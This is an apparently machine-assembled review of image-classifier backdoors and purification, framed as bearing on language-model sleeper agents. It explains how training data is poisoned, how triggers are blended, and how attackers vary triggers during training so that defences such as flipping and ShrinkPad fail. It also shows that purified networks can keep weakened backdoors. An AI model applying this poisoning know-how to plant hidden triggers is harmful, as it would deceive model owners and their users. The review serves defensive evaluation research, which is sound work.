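# Reactivating purified image-classifier backdoors with altered triggers, and what this implies for language-model sleeper agents

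## Backdoors in image classifiers and how their removal is judged

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "frog", "bird" or "stop sign". A backdoor in a classifier is a learned rule that makes it give an answer chosen by an attacker whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is in the picture. On all other pictures, the network behaves as its owner expects. Backdoors are a practical worry because few people train a large network from scratch on data they have inspected. Most scrape images from the web, pay another company to do the training, or adapt a network that somebody else trained.

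Training a replacement from scratch is often too expensive, so defenders have developed purification methods, which change the trained network, usually with a small amount of trustworthy data, until the backdoor stops working. Since 2024 several research groups have questioned whether these methods remove the backdoor or only stop one particular trigger from setting it off. The question also matters for sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well except when a cue is present. Image classifiers are easier to start with because an experimenter can specify a trigger down to the pixel and count exactly how often it works.

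### How poisoning plants a backdoor

The basic method comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They copied some of the training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed its label to a digit of their choice. They then trained an ordinary network on the original and altered images together, repeating this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits. The network's error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on the original images, and even in the worst case it gave the attacker's digit on all but 0.09% of the marked images. In a test with traffic signs, a yellow square the size of a Post-it note made the network classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign with a real Post-it note on it,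 which the network classified as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) explains why a network learns such a rule from a minority of its training images. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical settings) to reduce its error on the training labels, and the images it currently gets wrong change the weights most. A frog with a patch in the corner and the label "bird" is one such image, because what the network has learned about frogs leads it away from that label. All the mislabelled images have the patch and the clean images don't, so linking the patch to "bird" lowers the error on the mislabelled images without raising it on the clean ones.

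Turner and his co-authors tested this explanation by removing the need for a shortcut. They put the patch only on correctly labeled pictures of the target class, so the network could classify the poisoned images from their ordinary content. The attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the success rate passed 50% for only one class.

An attacker may need to poison very few images. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked a face-recognition network trained on about 600,000 photographs. They added 57 photographs to the training data, each showing a person with the same purple sunglasses edited onto their face, and labelled them all as one chosen person. After training, the network identified over 90% of test faces wearing those sunglasses as that person.

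An owner who checks such a network on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong, because those images don't contain the trigger. Retraining the network for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their American traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the old trigger sticker. The sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network that was retrained the same way but had no backdoor.

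### One formula for patches and blends

Most triggers enter a picture by mixing. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as

x′ = (1 − a) · x + a · t

where x is the clean image, t is an image of the trigger and x′ is the poisoned image. The remaining symbol, a, is a mask: it holds an opacity between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where a is 0 the clean image is untouched, and where a is 1 the trigger covers it completely.

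Images in CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection of small photographs used in much of this research, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high. A 3 × 3 patch in the lower-right corner has a = 1 inside the box and a = 0 everywhere else, so it completely replaces nine of the 1,024 pixels. A full-image blend with a = 0.1 everywhere can change every pixel, but none by more than a tenth of the brightness range. If an image pixel has brightness 200 and the corresponding trigger pixel has brightness 50, the patch changes the image pixel to 50 and the blend changes it to 185.

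Chen and colleagues pointed out that their glasses and blended patterns were two settings of a single function. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) keeps the same form, writing the mask *a* as the product of a binary region and a single opacity.

An attacker or experimenter can vary the trigger's location, appearance and opacity in the formula. Li and colleagues define location as the bottom right corner of the smallest box that covers every pixel where a is above zero, and appearance as the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. Opacity can differ between training and use. Chen and colleagues recommend making the trigger faint in the training images, where a person might notice it, and stronger when the attacker uses the backdoor.

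### The attacks that recur

Five attacks supply most of the evidence on purification.

The BadNets trigger, from Gu and colleagues, is an opaque patch at a fixed position in the corner of an image. Researchers usually add it to images from many classes and relabel them all as one target class.

The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a pattern into the whole image. They tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise as patterns. When they mixed the noise into 115 training faces at an opacity of 0.2, which makes it hard to see, the trigger worked on over 97% of faces at an opacity of 0.5.

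*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack. A second neural network hides a short string of text in each picture by changing the pixels almost invisibly. The changes differ from picture to picture, so the stamping formula no longer has a single t. The designers meant it to evade defences that look for one pattern common to all poisoned images.

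Turner and colleagues developed label-consistent poisoning in response to their own failed experiment. The attacker uses only correctly labelled images of the target class, so a person checking the data sees no mistakes. Before adding the trigger, the attacker slightly distorts each image to make its content harder to recognise, so the network again relies on the trigger. Training software often flips and crops images at random, so the attacker puts the trigger in all four corners to ensure that some copy of it survives.

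The trigger in *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) is a small, smooth warp of the whole picture. It adds no pattern, so the stamping formula does not cover it. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the standard way learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself, so they added training pictures with other, randomly altered warps and the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 94.15% of clean pictures, gave the target class on 99.55% of pictures with the right warp, and correctly classified 93.55% of pictures with a wrong warp. This training in effect taught the network not to treat similar warps as the trigger, which matters for any later attempt to activate the backdoor with an altered trigger.

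### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a backdoored network. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, not already of the target class, that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write the second as a conditional probability,

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ]

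where f is the network, T is the operation that adds the trigger and y is the true class of the image x.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "airplane". The network classifies 9,400 of the clean pictures correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The ASR is the share of the 9,000 non-airplane pictures that the network classifies as "airplane" when the trigger is added. If it does this for 8,991 of them, the ASR is 99.9%. If purification reduces that number to 90, the ASR falls to 1%. The airplane pictures are excluded because even a network with no backdoor would classify most of them as "airplane", which would add close to ten percentage points to the ASR.

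Even a classifier with no backdoor has an ASR above zero, because some of its ordinary mistakes land on the target class by chance. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured this on a control network trained only on clean data. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.07%, and its ASR on four triggers was between 0.57% and 0.90%. Chance errors account for most of that, since an error rate of 4.93% spread evenly over nine wrong classes puts about 0.55% in each.

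### The usual test for removal

The standard test of a purification method uses these two numbers. A researcher plants a known backdoor, confirms that it works, applies the method with a small set of clean images, and measures both numbers again. If the ASR on the original trigger has fallen to nearly zero and clean accuracy has barely changed, the researcher counts the backdoor as removed.

BackdoorBench is the common benchmark for this work. It supplies shared code for the main attacks and defences and a fixed protocol for comparing them across datasets and network designs. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an expanded version with further metrics, including robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. The paper also notes that studies outside a common framework differ widely in their protocols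 and in their assumptions about the attacker, and that a method's results can depend on the source of its clean images.

Min and colleagues ran a typical version of this test. They used BackdoorBench to plant four backdoors (BadNets, Blended, SSBA and label-consistent) in a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized network, with triggers in 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images (2,500 of 50,000). Before purification, the ASR was between 96% and 100%. They then applied five published purification methods, some of which prune the network while others retrain it. By the usual standard, every method removed every backdoor. Across all twenty combinations, the ASR fell below 6%, and in most of them below 3%, while clean accuracy stayed above 92%.

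Studies differ on how low the ASR must be for a backdoor to count as removed. Song and colleagues gave each method a trusted clean set equal to 5% of the training data, accepted any result with an ASR of 10% or less, and chose the accepted result with the best clean accuracy. This threshold is lenient. One accepted result, plain fine-tuning against WaNet on CIFAR-10, has an average ASR of 9.83%, more than ten times what Min and colleagues measured on their never-backdoored control, though with different triggers.

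Clean accuracy can also mislead. When Song and colleagues purified a BadNets model by pruning on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, overall clean accuracy fell by only 1.91 points, but accuracy on the target class fell by 52 points. A network that never predicted the target label would have an ASR of zero and, with a hundred equally common classes, would lose at most one point of clean accuracy. Part of a low ASR may therefore come from the network predicting the target label less often in general, while some of its response to the trigger remains.

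Only someone who knows the trigger can measure a backdoor's ASR. Researchers can do this because they planted the trigger, but a hospital or carmaker that has downloaded a suspicious network cannot. It can instead pick a removal method that did well on benchmark backdoors and trust that the result will carry over to its own network. Weaknesses in the benchmark test therefore also affect how well backdoors are removed in practice.

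### One trigger and one set of weights

The usual test uses only one of a very large number of possible triggers. A 3 × 3 patch fits into a 32 × 32 picture at 900 positions, and the test uses the position from training. Colour, size and opacity multiply the possibilities. For Blended, Min and colleagues train at an opacity of 0.1 and test at 0.2, so their "original" trigger is already a stronger version of the one the network learned from, but they still test a single setting, fixed in advance.

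The test also measures the ASR only for the weights that purification produced. People routinely fine-tune a network further before deploying it, which changes the weights. A low ASR for the purified weights does not establish that the ASR is low for nearby weights, or how little training would make it high.

So a network can pass either because it has lost the rule that ties the trigger to the target class, or because it has kept most of that rule but the original trigger is slightly too weak to activate it. Telling these cases apart takes two further experiments.

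One test is to move, resize, recolour or strengthen the trigger, or deliberately tune it against the purified model, and check whether it still produces the target class. Success is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same image fails on a control model that was never backdoored, because a computer search can find small image changes that fool almost any classifier.

The other is to change the weights by training the purified model briefly on a few poisoned images, to see whether it regains the backdoor faster than a clean network would learn it. This comparison requires using too few images to teach a clean network the backdoor. Min and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 as few as ten BadNets images would considerably raise a clean network's ASR, so they gave their purified models five.

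## How purification methods suppress a backdoor

Most purification methods start from the network's weights and a small set of clean images, without the trigger or the target class. Experimenters commonly use 5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, too few to train a good replacement network. The methods differ in which weights they change and what they substitute for the missing trigger.

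### Pruning

A network processes an image through layers of neurons, small computing units that respond to particular features. Pruning methods assume that some neurons contribute to the backdoor and little else, and switch those neurons off.

Fine-Pruning (2018) removes the neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. The idea is that triggered and clean images activate different paths through the network, so a neuron that hardly responds to clean images may belong to the backdoor. Removing neurons lowers accuracy, so the method then fine-tunes the remaining network on the clean images to recover it.

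Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, measured the effects of pruning and fine-tuning separately. They used CIFAR-10, triggers in 10% of the training images, and PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18. Pruning alone left the ASR at 97.22% for BadNets and 99.31% for Blended, while clean accuracy fell to about 82%. Fine-tuning the pruned networks lowered the ASR to 0.84% and 8.32% and restored clean accuracy to about 92%. Pruning still helped against Blended, since fine-tuning the same network without pruning it first left an ASR of 82.22%.

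Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) slightly disturbs a network's neurons, searching for the changes that most increase its loss on clean images. The loss measures how badly the network's answers fit the labels. ANP then masks the neurons that are most sensitive to these disturbances, on the assumption that backdoor neurons are unusually sensitive. The result depends heavily on the cut-off the user chooses for how many neurons to remove. In their 2024 study, Min and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.4 to 0.9 and reported the one that gave the best combination of low ASR and high clean accuracy. A defender could not choose this way because they cannot measure the ASR.

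Both methods judge neurons by their behaviour on clean images. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) compares such judgements with a more direct measure, the trigger-activated change, which is the average difference in a neuron's output between images with the trigger and the same images without it. The paper reports that pruning methods, which have no triggered images, are often poor at identifying the neurons with large changes. A pruned network can therefore keep neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, and neither pruning objective penalises this.

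### Fine-tuning on clean images

Plain fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the clean images with their correct labels. It can change every weight but may change them very little. On Blended, Zhu and colleagues found that 100 passes through the clean images lowered the ASR only from 97.71% to 82.22%. Doubling the number of clean images lowered it to 77.20%.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the backdoored network already classifying the clean images well, so its loss on them is low and training makes only small corrections. They compared the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer before and after fine-tuning and found that the size of their weights had barely changed. The triggered images still formed a tight, separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Some triggers are much less persistent, and the same fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 1.70% for BadNets and 1.26%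 for WaNet.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* that fine-tuning works worse when the attacker has poisoned fewer images. With triggers in 1% of the training data, the ASR after fine-tuning was still 99.83% for BadNets and 82.36% for Blended. To find out why, they plotted the internal features of networks with a Blended backdoor. At 10% poisoning, the features of triggered images were separate from those of clean images in the target class, so retraining the last layer could stop the network from giving triggered images the target label. At 1%, the two groups overlapped, and the last layer could not separate them.

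For the Blended attack at 10% poisoning, Min and colleagues report that plain fine-tuning removes the backdoor, while Zhu and colleagues report an ASR above 80% afterward. The two groups used slightly different networks and training settings, and neither isolated the cause of the discrepancy. Whether plain fine-tuning works against a given attack seems to depend on such details.

Later methods change the objective so that the weights have to move further. Neural Attention Distillation first fine-tunes a copy of the network, called the teacher, and then fine-tunes the original under the teacher's guidance. This helps somewhat. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the ASR on Blended fell to 55.04%. But because the teacher has only been through plain fine-tuning, it can pass on whatever part of the backdoor remains.

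FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, seeks a flat minimum, a set of weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It solves

min over w, max over ε of L(w + ε), with ‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where w stands for all the network's weights, L is the loss on clean images, ε is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its size. At each step the method finds the ε that makes the loss worst, works out a correction at those disturbed weights, and applies it to w. Because the disturbed network makes more mistakes on the clean images, the corrections are much larger than in plain fine-tuning. The division by |w| lets large weights change more. Zhu and colleagues chose this because, in the ten backdoored networks they examined, the neurons that responded most to the trigger also tended to have large weights.

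Changing the objective lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 38.81% with plain fine-tuning to 2.47% with FT-SAM, with almost the same clean accuracy. However, the loss L is still computed only on clean images, so a model at a flat minimum of that loss can still contain the backdoor. The method also depends on the backdoor residing mostly in large weights.

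Feature Shift Tuning (FST), the method that Min and colleagues proposed in 2023, targets the last layer. They had first tried replacing that layer with random weights, freezing it, and retraining the rest of the network. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5% this reduced the average ASR from 89.94% to 15.11%, but clean accuracy fell by almost three points. FST also starts with a random last layer but trains the whole network, with an added penalty:

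min over θ, w of average ℓ(wᵀφ(θ; x), y) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

Here φ is the network without its last layer. It has weights θ and turns an image x into a list of features. The last layer has weights w, which were w₀ in the backdoored network. The average is over the clean images, ℓ is the loss on one of them, y is its correct label, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty ⟨w, w₀⟩ is an inner product, the sum of each new weight multiplied by the corresponding old one. If the old layer had just two weights, (3, 4), keeping them would give 25, changing them to (4, −3) would give 0, and reversing them to (−3, −4) would give −25. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes the new layer away from the old one. The condition on the length of w stops training from lowering the penalty indefinitely by enlarging the weights. With a different last layer, the earlier layers have to produce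 different features to keep classifying the clean images correctly, and this shift is meant to break the link between trigger and target class. Min and colleagues found that FST still worked with only 50 clean images.

But the formula does not specify where a triggered image's features end up. The earlier layers could shift clean and triggered features together, and the new last layer could still assign the triggered features to the target class. FST makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

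### Adversarial unlearning

Another group of methods uses adversarial perturbations as substitutes for the trigger. These are changes to an image's pixels, chosen by a computer search to make the network misclassify the image.

I-BAU searches for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on many images at once, as a trigger does. It then trains the network to classify the images correctly with the pattern added, and repeats the search on the improved network. As a formula, this is

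min over θ, max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of average ℓ(f(θ; x + δ), y)

where f is the network, θ now stands for all its weights, δ is the perturbation and r limits its size. The form resembles that of FT-SAM, but the worst-case change is to the image and not to the weights.

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) uses a narrower set of perturbations. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finding adversarial examples shared by the backdoored network and the network being purified, and training the second network to classify them correctly.

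Both methods can reduce the ASR a great deal, but they lower accuracy more. In the ten-attack comparison on CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the average ASR to 5.73%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.24% to 88.19%. In tests by Iwahana and colleagues, SAU reduced the average ASR to 1.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.73% to 89.96%. I-BAU did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes. The average ASR there was still 60.54%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger images make I-BAU's search harder.

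These objectives train the model to resist the perturbations that the search finds, which may be unrelated to the backdoor. The real trigger may also lie outside the permitted range. For example, an opaque patch can change nine pixels from black to white, which a pattern limited to slight changes in each pixel cannot reproduce.

The unknown target class causes a further difficulty. Zhu and colleagues (2025) start with the losses they would use if they knew the trigger and the target. They then replace the trigger with an adversarial perturbation, and the target with the wrong class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability for each image. When that guess was inaccurate, their original method could fail to remove the backdoor, or the ASR would fluctuate during training.

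### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion methods search for the attacker's pattern. Neural Cleanse, for example, finds a candidate trigger, adds it to clean images, and retrains the network to label those images correctly.

If the search succeeds, the defender has training examples aimed directly at the backdoor, but it often fails. In the ten-attack comparison, Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR on BadNets to 0.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. Blended kept an ASR of 84.31%. For four other attacks, including SSBA and WaNet, the ASR was the same to two decimal places before and after treatment, which suggests that the method found no trigger to train against. Those attacks use sample-specific changes, warps or faint patterns across the whole image, which a search for one compact pattern is poorly suited to find.

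BTI-DBF is a newer method of the same kind. It first separates the features the network uses for clean images, then trains a second network to generate images with a reconstructed trigger. Min and colleagues used the version that fine-tunes the backdoored network on these images, with correct labels, alongside ordinary clean ones. They think the reconstructed triggers still miss part of what the network has learned about the real one. They infer this from how networks purified with BTI-DBF respond to later retraining, not from comparing the reconstructed and real triggers directly.

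Iwahana and colleagues work on the features that enter the last layer instead of reconstructing pixels, because a trigger can only affect the answer by changing those features. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the features that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. Because the last layer is linear, this is a standard optimisation problem with a single best solution, and the method cannot get stuck on a worse one.

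Training on poisoned images tends to move the boundary of the target class closer to the images of other classes, so a smaller shift is enough to reach it. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the shift for the target class was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over all classes, compared with 1.48 for the most unusual class in a clean network. The method uses this difference to identify the target class, then fine-tunes the network to give every clean image its correct label even after the shift. The average ASR over the six attacks fell to 2.43%, with clean accuracy at 92.24%. ASR was highest for BadNets, at 10.88%.

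The calculated shift closely resembled the real trigger-activated change, so it is a better substitute than an arbitrary adversarial perturbation. But the method calculates one shift for all images, while a real trigger can affect each image differently, and the user has to set a different threshold for identifying the target class on different datasets.

### Exact purification as a reference

Exact purification directly reverses the attacker's training by fine-tuning the network on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger. If the attacker labelled a frog with a patch as "bird", exact purification trains the network on frogs with the patch, labelled "frog". Min and colleagues put the real trigger on 10% of their clean tuning images and trained for 20 passes.

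This method requires the trigger, so defenders can rarely use it. Researchers use the result as a reference for what purification could achieve with the right training examples. Even then, the tuning images contain the trigger only in the form the researcher added, so the network does not learn about a trigger that has been moved or strengthened.

### Attack success rate straight after purification

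The table below shows the ASR (%) for each attack in the CIFAR-10 test by Min and colleagues described earlier, which used 5% poisoning, and adds results for exact purification. The last column shows the average drop in clean accuracy across the four attacks, in percentage points, calculated from their figures.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Label-consistent | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
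| None | 99.99 | 100.0 | 96.38 | 99.99 | – |
| ANP | 4.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| I-BAU | 1.61 | 5.77 | 1.63 | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| FT-SAM | 2.14 | 2.01 | 4.80 | 3.14 | 1.50 |
| FST | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 | 1.94 |
| Exact purification | 0.94 | 3.37 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.05 |

The five practical methods each reduce clean accuracy by 0.15 to 2.39 points. FST has a lower ASR than exact purification on three of the four attacks, although it never uses the real trigger. But when the same researchers later retrained the purified networks on a few poisoned images, FST had a much higher ASR than exact purification.

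A purification method that reaches a low ASR in one study does not always do so in another. Iwahana and colleagues tested several of the same methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, at 10% poisoning and with a partly different set of attacks. ANP left an average ASR of 49.34% and FST left 39.93%. On BadNets, FST left 100%, compared with 0.78% in the table above. The higher poisoning rate is unlikely to explain the difference, since fine-tuning generally works better when more images are poisoned. Fine-Pruning also left BadNets at 100%, although Zhu and colleagues had measured 0.84% at the same poisoning rate on a similar network.

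FT-SAM was more consistent on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 2.02%. But on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it left the BadNets trigger working on every image, while SAU reduced the ASR to zero. No method in these comparisons achieved both a low ASR and high clean accuracy on every attack and dataset. Results also differed between laboratories, which suggests that settings matter about as much as the choice of method.

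### What clean images leave undecided

These failures have a common cause. A network has millions of weights, and many settings of them classify 2,500 clean images correctly. Some of those settings label a frog with a patch "frog" and others give it the target label, but their loss on clean images is the same. The backdoored network already has a low loss on clean images, which is why plain fine-tuning can stop so close to where it began.

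Each of the more elaborate methods adds a condition that excludes some of these settings. FST excludes settings whose last layer is similar to the original, FT-SAM excludes those where a small change in the weights causes many errors, and I-BAU excludes those where a small universal perturbation can fool the network. None of these conditions involves the real trigger, so a network can satisfy them all and still keep a weakened form of the backdoor.

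The choice of clean images affects how far purification moves the weights. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared clean images from the original training set with images the network had never seen. The original images preserved clean accuracy best, but plain fine-tuning on them did little against the Blended attack, where unseen images worked better. Wei and colleagues think this is because the network fits unseen images less well, so training on them moves the weights further from their backdoored values.

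That movement also damages what the network has learned about ordinary pictures. For networks with a BadNets backdoor, plain fine-tuning on held-out CIFAR-10 images gave a clean accuracy of 88.72%, compared with 76.42% when Wei and colleagues used similar pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection from the web. FT-SAM's clean accuracy fell from 90.20% to 79.66% in the same comparison. The ASR was below 2% in all four cases, so the ImageNet pictures helped little against a trigger that was already easy to suppress.

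Wei and colleagues propose to reduce the damage by adjusting each unfamiliar image slightly until the backdoored network classifies it more confidently as its correct class. This raised the accuracy of plain fine-tuning on the ImageNet pictures to 85.06%. For some other combinations of method and data, the ASR rose by up to about one percentage point. They attribute the increase to the adjustment, because images that suit the backdoored network better also do less to push its weights away from the backdoor.

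## Moving, resizing and blending the trigger

A network that no longer responds to the original trigger may still respond to the same trigger when it is moved, resized, recoloured or blended at another strength. Unlike an optimised trigger, a transformed trigger requires no search against the model, so testing purification with one takes little compute. To interpret the results, we need to know how an intact backdoor responds to the same changes. The fullest measurements come from unpurified backdoored models, and they vary widely between attacks.

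### Position and brightness

Li and colleagues separately tested two simple changes to the trigger. They planted a BadNets backdoor in two networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10. The trigger was a 3 × 3 patch of black and grey pixels in the lower-right corner. A quarter of the training images carried it, far more than the 5% or 10% common in purification studies. With the patch in its original position, the ASR was 100%. Moving it two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the image's width, reduced the ASR to below 50%.

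When a 3×3 patch moves sideways by two pixels, it covers only three of its nine original pixels, and after three pixels it covers none. The early layers of these networks apply the same small filters everywhere in the image, so they can still detect the moved patch. Later layers combine the filters' responses in ways that can depend on position. In this experiment, the patch was always in the same corner during training, because Li and colleagues added it after the usual random cropping.

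If an attacker slips poisoned files into somebody else's dataset, the victim's software would crop the images with the patch already on them, so the network would see the patch in slightly different places during training. The experiment may therefore understate how well a moved trigger works on a network poisoned this way.

To test appearance, Li and colleagues left the patch in place and changed its grey pixels from a brightness of 128 to other values between 0 and 255. Darker values sharply reduced the ASR, but brighter ones did not, perhaps because the network relied on the contrast between the grey and black pixels. That contrast grows as the grey gets brighter and disappears when its brightness reaches zero. They caution that appearance can change in too many ways for one test to establish a general rule.

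Random changes to the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of the whole image had little effect on the ASR, which stayed above 92% for all three attacks that Li and colleagues tried on ResNet-34. Random noise did not stop the BadNets trigger either. At the highest noise level, the network's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the trigger still worked on every image.

### Flipping and shrinking the image

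Since the trigger's position matters so much, a user can disrupt a trigger without knowing what it looks like by transforming every image before the network classifies it. Li and colleagues tried flipping images left to right. They also tried a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and then adds black borders of random width to restore its original size.

The table shows the ASR (%) on ResNet-34. "Blended patch" is a 3 × 3 patch at an opacity of 0.2. Li and colleagues call this attack Blended, a name that usually refers to a full-image pattern. "Fixed" means the trigger stayed the same throughout training, and "varied" means the attacker randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training.

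| Attack | Trigger in training | Unchanged image | Flipped | Shrunk by 2 pixels | Shrunk by 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed | 100.0 | 0.8 | 14.9 | 1.5 |
| BadNets | Varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended patch | Fixed | 100.0 | 0.8 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Blended patch | Varied | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | Fixed | 98.7 | 98.8 | 24.2 | 4.8 |
| Label-consistent | Varied | 96.4 | 97.3 | 97.4 | 98.7 |

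Flipping moves the BadNets patch from the lower-right corner to the lower-left, where it never appeared in training. Flipping has no effect on the label-consistent attack, because its symmetrical trigger looks the same afterwards.

Shrinking by four pixels reduced the ASR to below 5% for all three fixed triggers on both VGG-19 and ResNet-34. Shrinking changes both the size and position of the trigger. When a 32-pixel image shrinks to 28 pixels, a three-pixel patch becomes about 2.6 pixels wide and its edges blur. If every placement of the smaller image is equally likely, only one in 25 puts the corner of the patch back where it was. After a two-pixel shrink, one placement in nine does, and the others shift it by at most two pixels in each direction. This may be why more triggers still worked after the smaller shrink, including the label-consistent trigger on VGG-19, which had an ASR of 67.1%.

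Flipping lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the four-pixel shrink lowered it by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Both methods change only the image, not the network, so the backdoor remains intact. A researcher who saw only an ASR of 1.5% would count it as removed.

### How training sets the breadth of a trigger

The attacker can counter this defence by varying the trigger during training. In simplified form, the network's training then solves

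min over w of average ℓ(f(w; T(x′, θ)), target) + average ℓ(f(w; x), y)

where f is the network, w its weights and ℓ the loss on one image. The first average is over poisoned images x′ and the second over clean images x with their correct labels y. T is the transformation and θ its random settings: whether to flip the image, how far to shrink it and where to place it. Training on every possible θ would take too long, so the attacker draws one setting each time the network trains on a poisoned image, as Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*.

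With this change, the BadNets trigger worked on every flipped or shrunken image, on both networks. The label-consistent attack also succeeded more often on these images, but on VGG-19 its ASR on unchanged images dropped from 95.6% to 86.0%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to that attack's smaller number of poisoned images, since a network needs more examples to learn a more varied trigger.

ShrinkPad leaves black borders, and if only the poisoned training images had them, the network could have learned the border itself as a trigger. The researchers therefore applied the same random transformations to the clean training images, so a border alone did not predict the target class.

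The network learned to tolerate about as much variation as its training included. When the attacker shrank the poisoned images by up to four pixels during training, the ASR stayed high for shrinks up to that size at test time and fell steeply beyond it.

Training determines the network's answers only on images like those in the training set. If the patch is fixed, no training image has it three pixels to the left, with either the correct label or the target label. The network's response to such an image depends on what it learned from the other images. Varying the trigger during training adds images with altered triggers and the target label, which makes the backdoor respond to a wider range of triggers.

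An attacker can narrow the range of triggers that work by also training on images with similar alterations and their correct labels. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *BATT*, an attack whose trigger is a rotation of the whole image. They rotated 5% of the training images by 16 degrees and gave them the target label. They rotated the rest by random angles of up to 10 degrees in either direction and kept the correct labels. When test images were rotated by 16 degrees, the resulting networks assigned the target class to 99.70% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.97% of traffic-sign images. On the traffic signs, the ASR fell steeply at other angles, although some angles close to 16 degrees still worked fairly often. WaNet narrows its trigger in a similar way, by training on correctly labelled images that are warped in other ways.

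Li and colleagues also identified the parts of each layer that contributed most to the network's answer for 100 test images. When the trigger had been fixed in training, the network used much the same parts for an image with a transformed trigger as for a clean image. If the trigger had varied, those parts were instead much the same as for an image with the original trigger. So a network trained on a fixed trigger seems to process an image with a displaced patch almost as if the patch were absent, rather than weakly activating the backdoor.

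Two backdoors can thus have the same ASR on the original trigger and still differ greatly in which other triggers activate them. A purification test that uses only the original trigger cannot distinguish them.

### Changing the opacity

Making a trigger stronger differs from moving it. With a single opacity a, the stamping formula can be rearranged as

x′ − x = a · (t − x)

where x is the clean image, t the trigger image and x′ the result. Suppose that brightness runs from 0 to 1, an image pixel has the value 0.6 and the trigger pixel above it has the value 1.0. At an opacity of 0.1, the result is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64. At 0.2, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.68. The displacement from the original value doubles, from 0.04 to 0.08.

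Doubling a blended trigger's opacity changes every pixel twice as much in the same direction, whereas moving a patch changes a different set of pixels. If the network's score for the target class keeps rising as the opacity increases, a stronger trigger will succeed where a faint one fails. This is a reasonable expectation but not guaranteed, because networks are not linear.

In face recognition, Chen and colleagues found that making the trigger more opaque at test time made it work better for every combination of settings they tried. They counted an attack as successful only if the network named the target person with a confidence above 0.85. In one test, they blended a random-noise trigger into 1,154 training images at an opacity of 0.1. The trigger then worked on 44.90% of faces at that same opacity, but on 95.63% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5. When they trained at 0.2 instead, it worked on 93.15%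 of faces at the training opacity but only 14.17% at 0.1.

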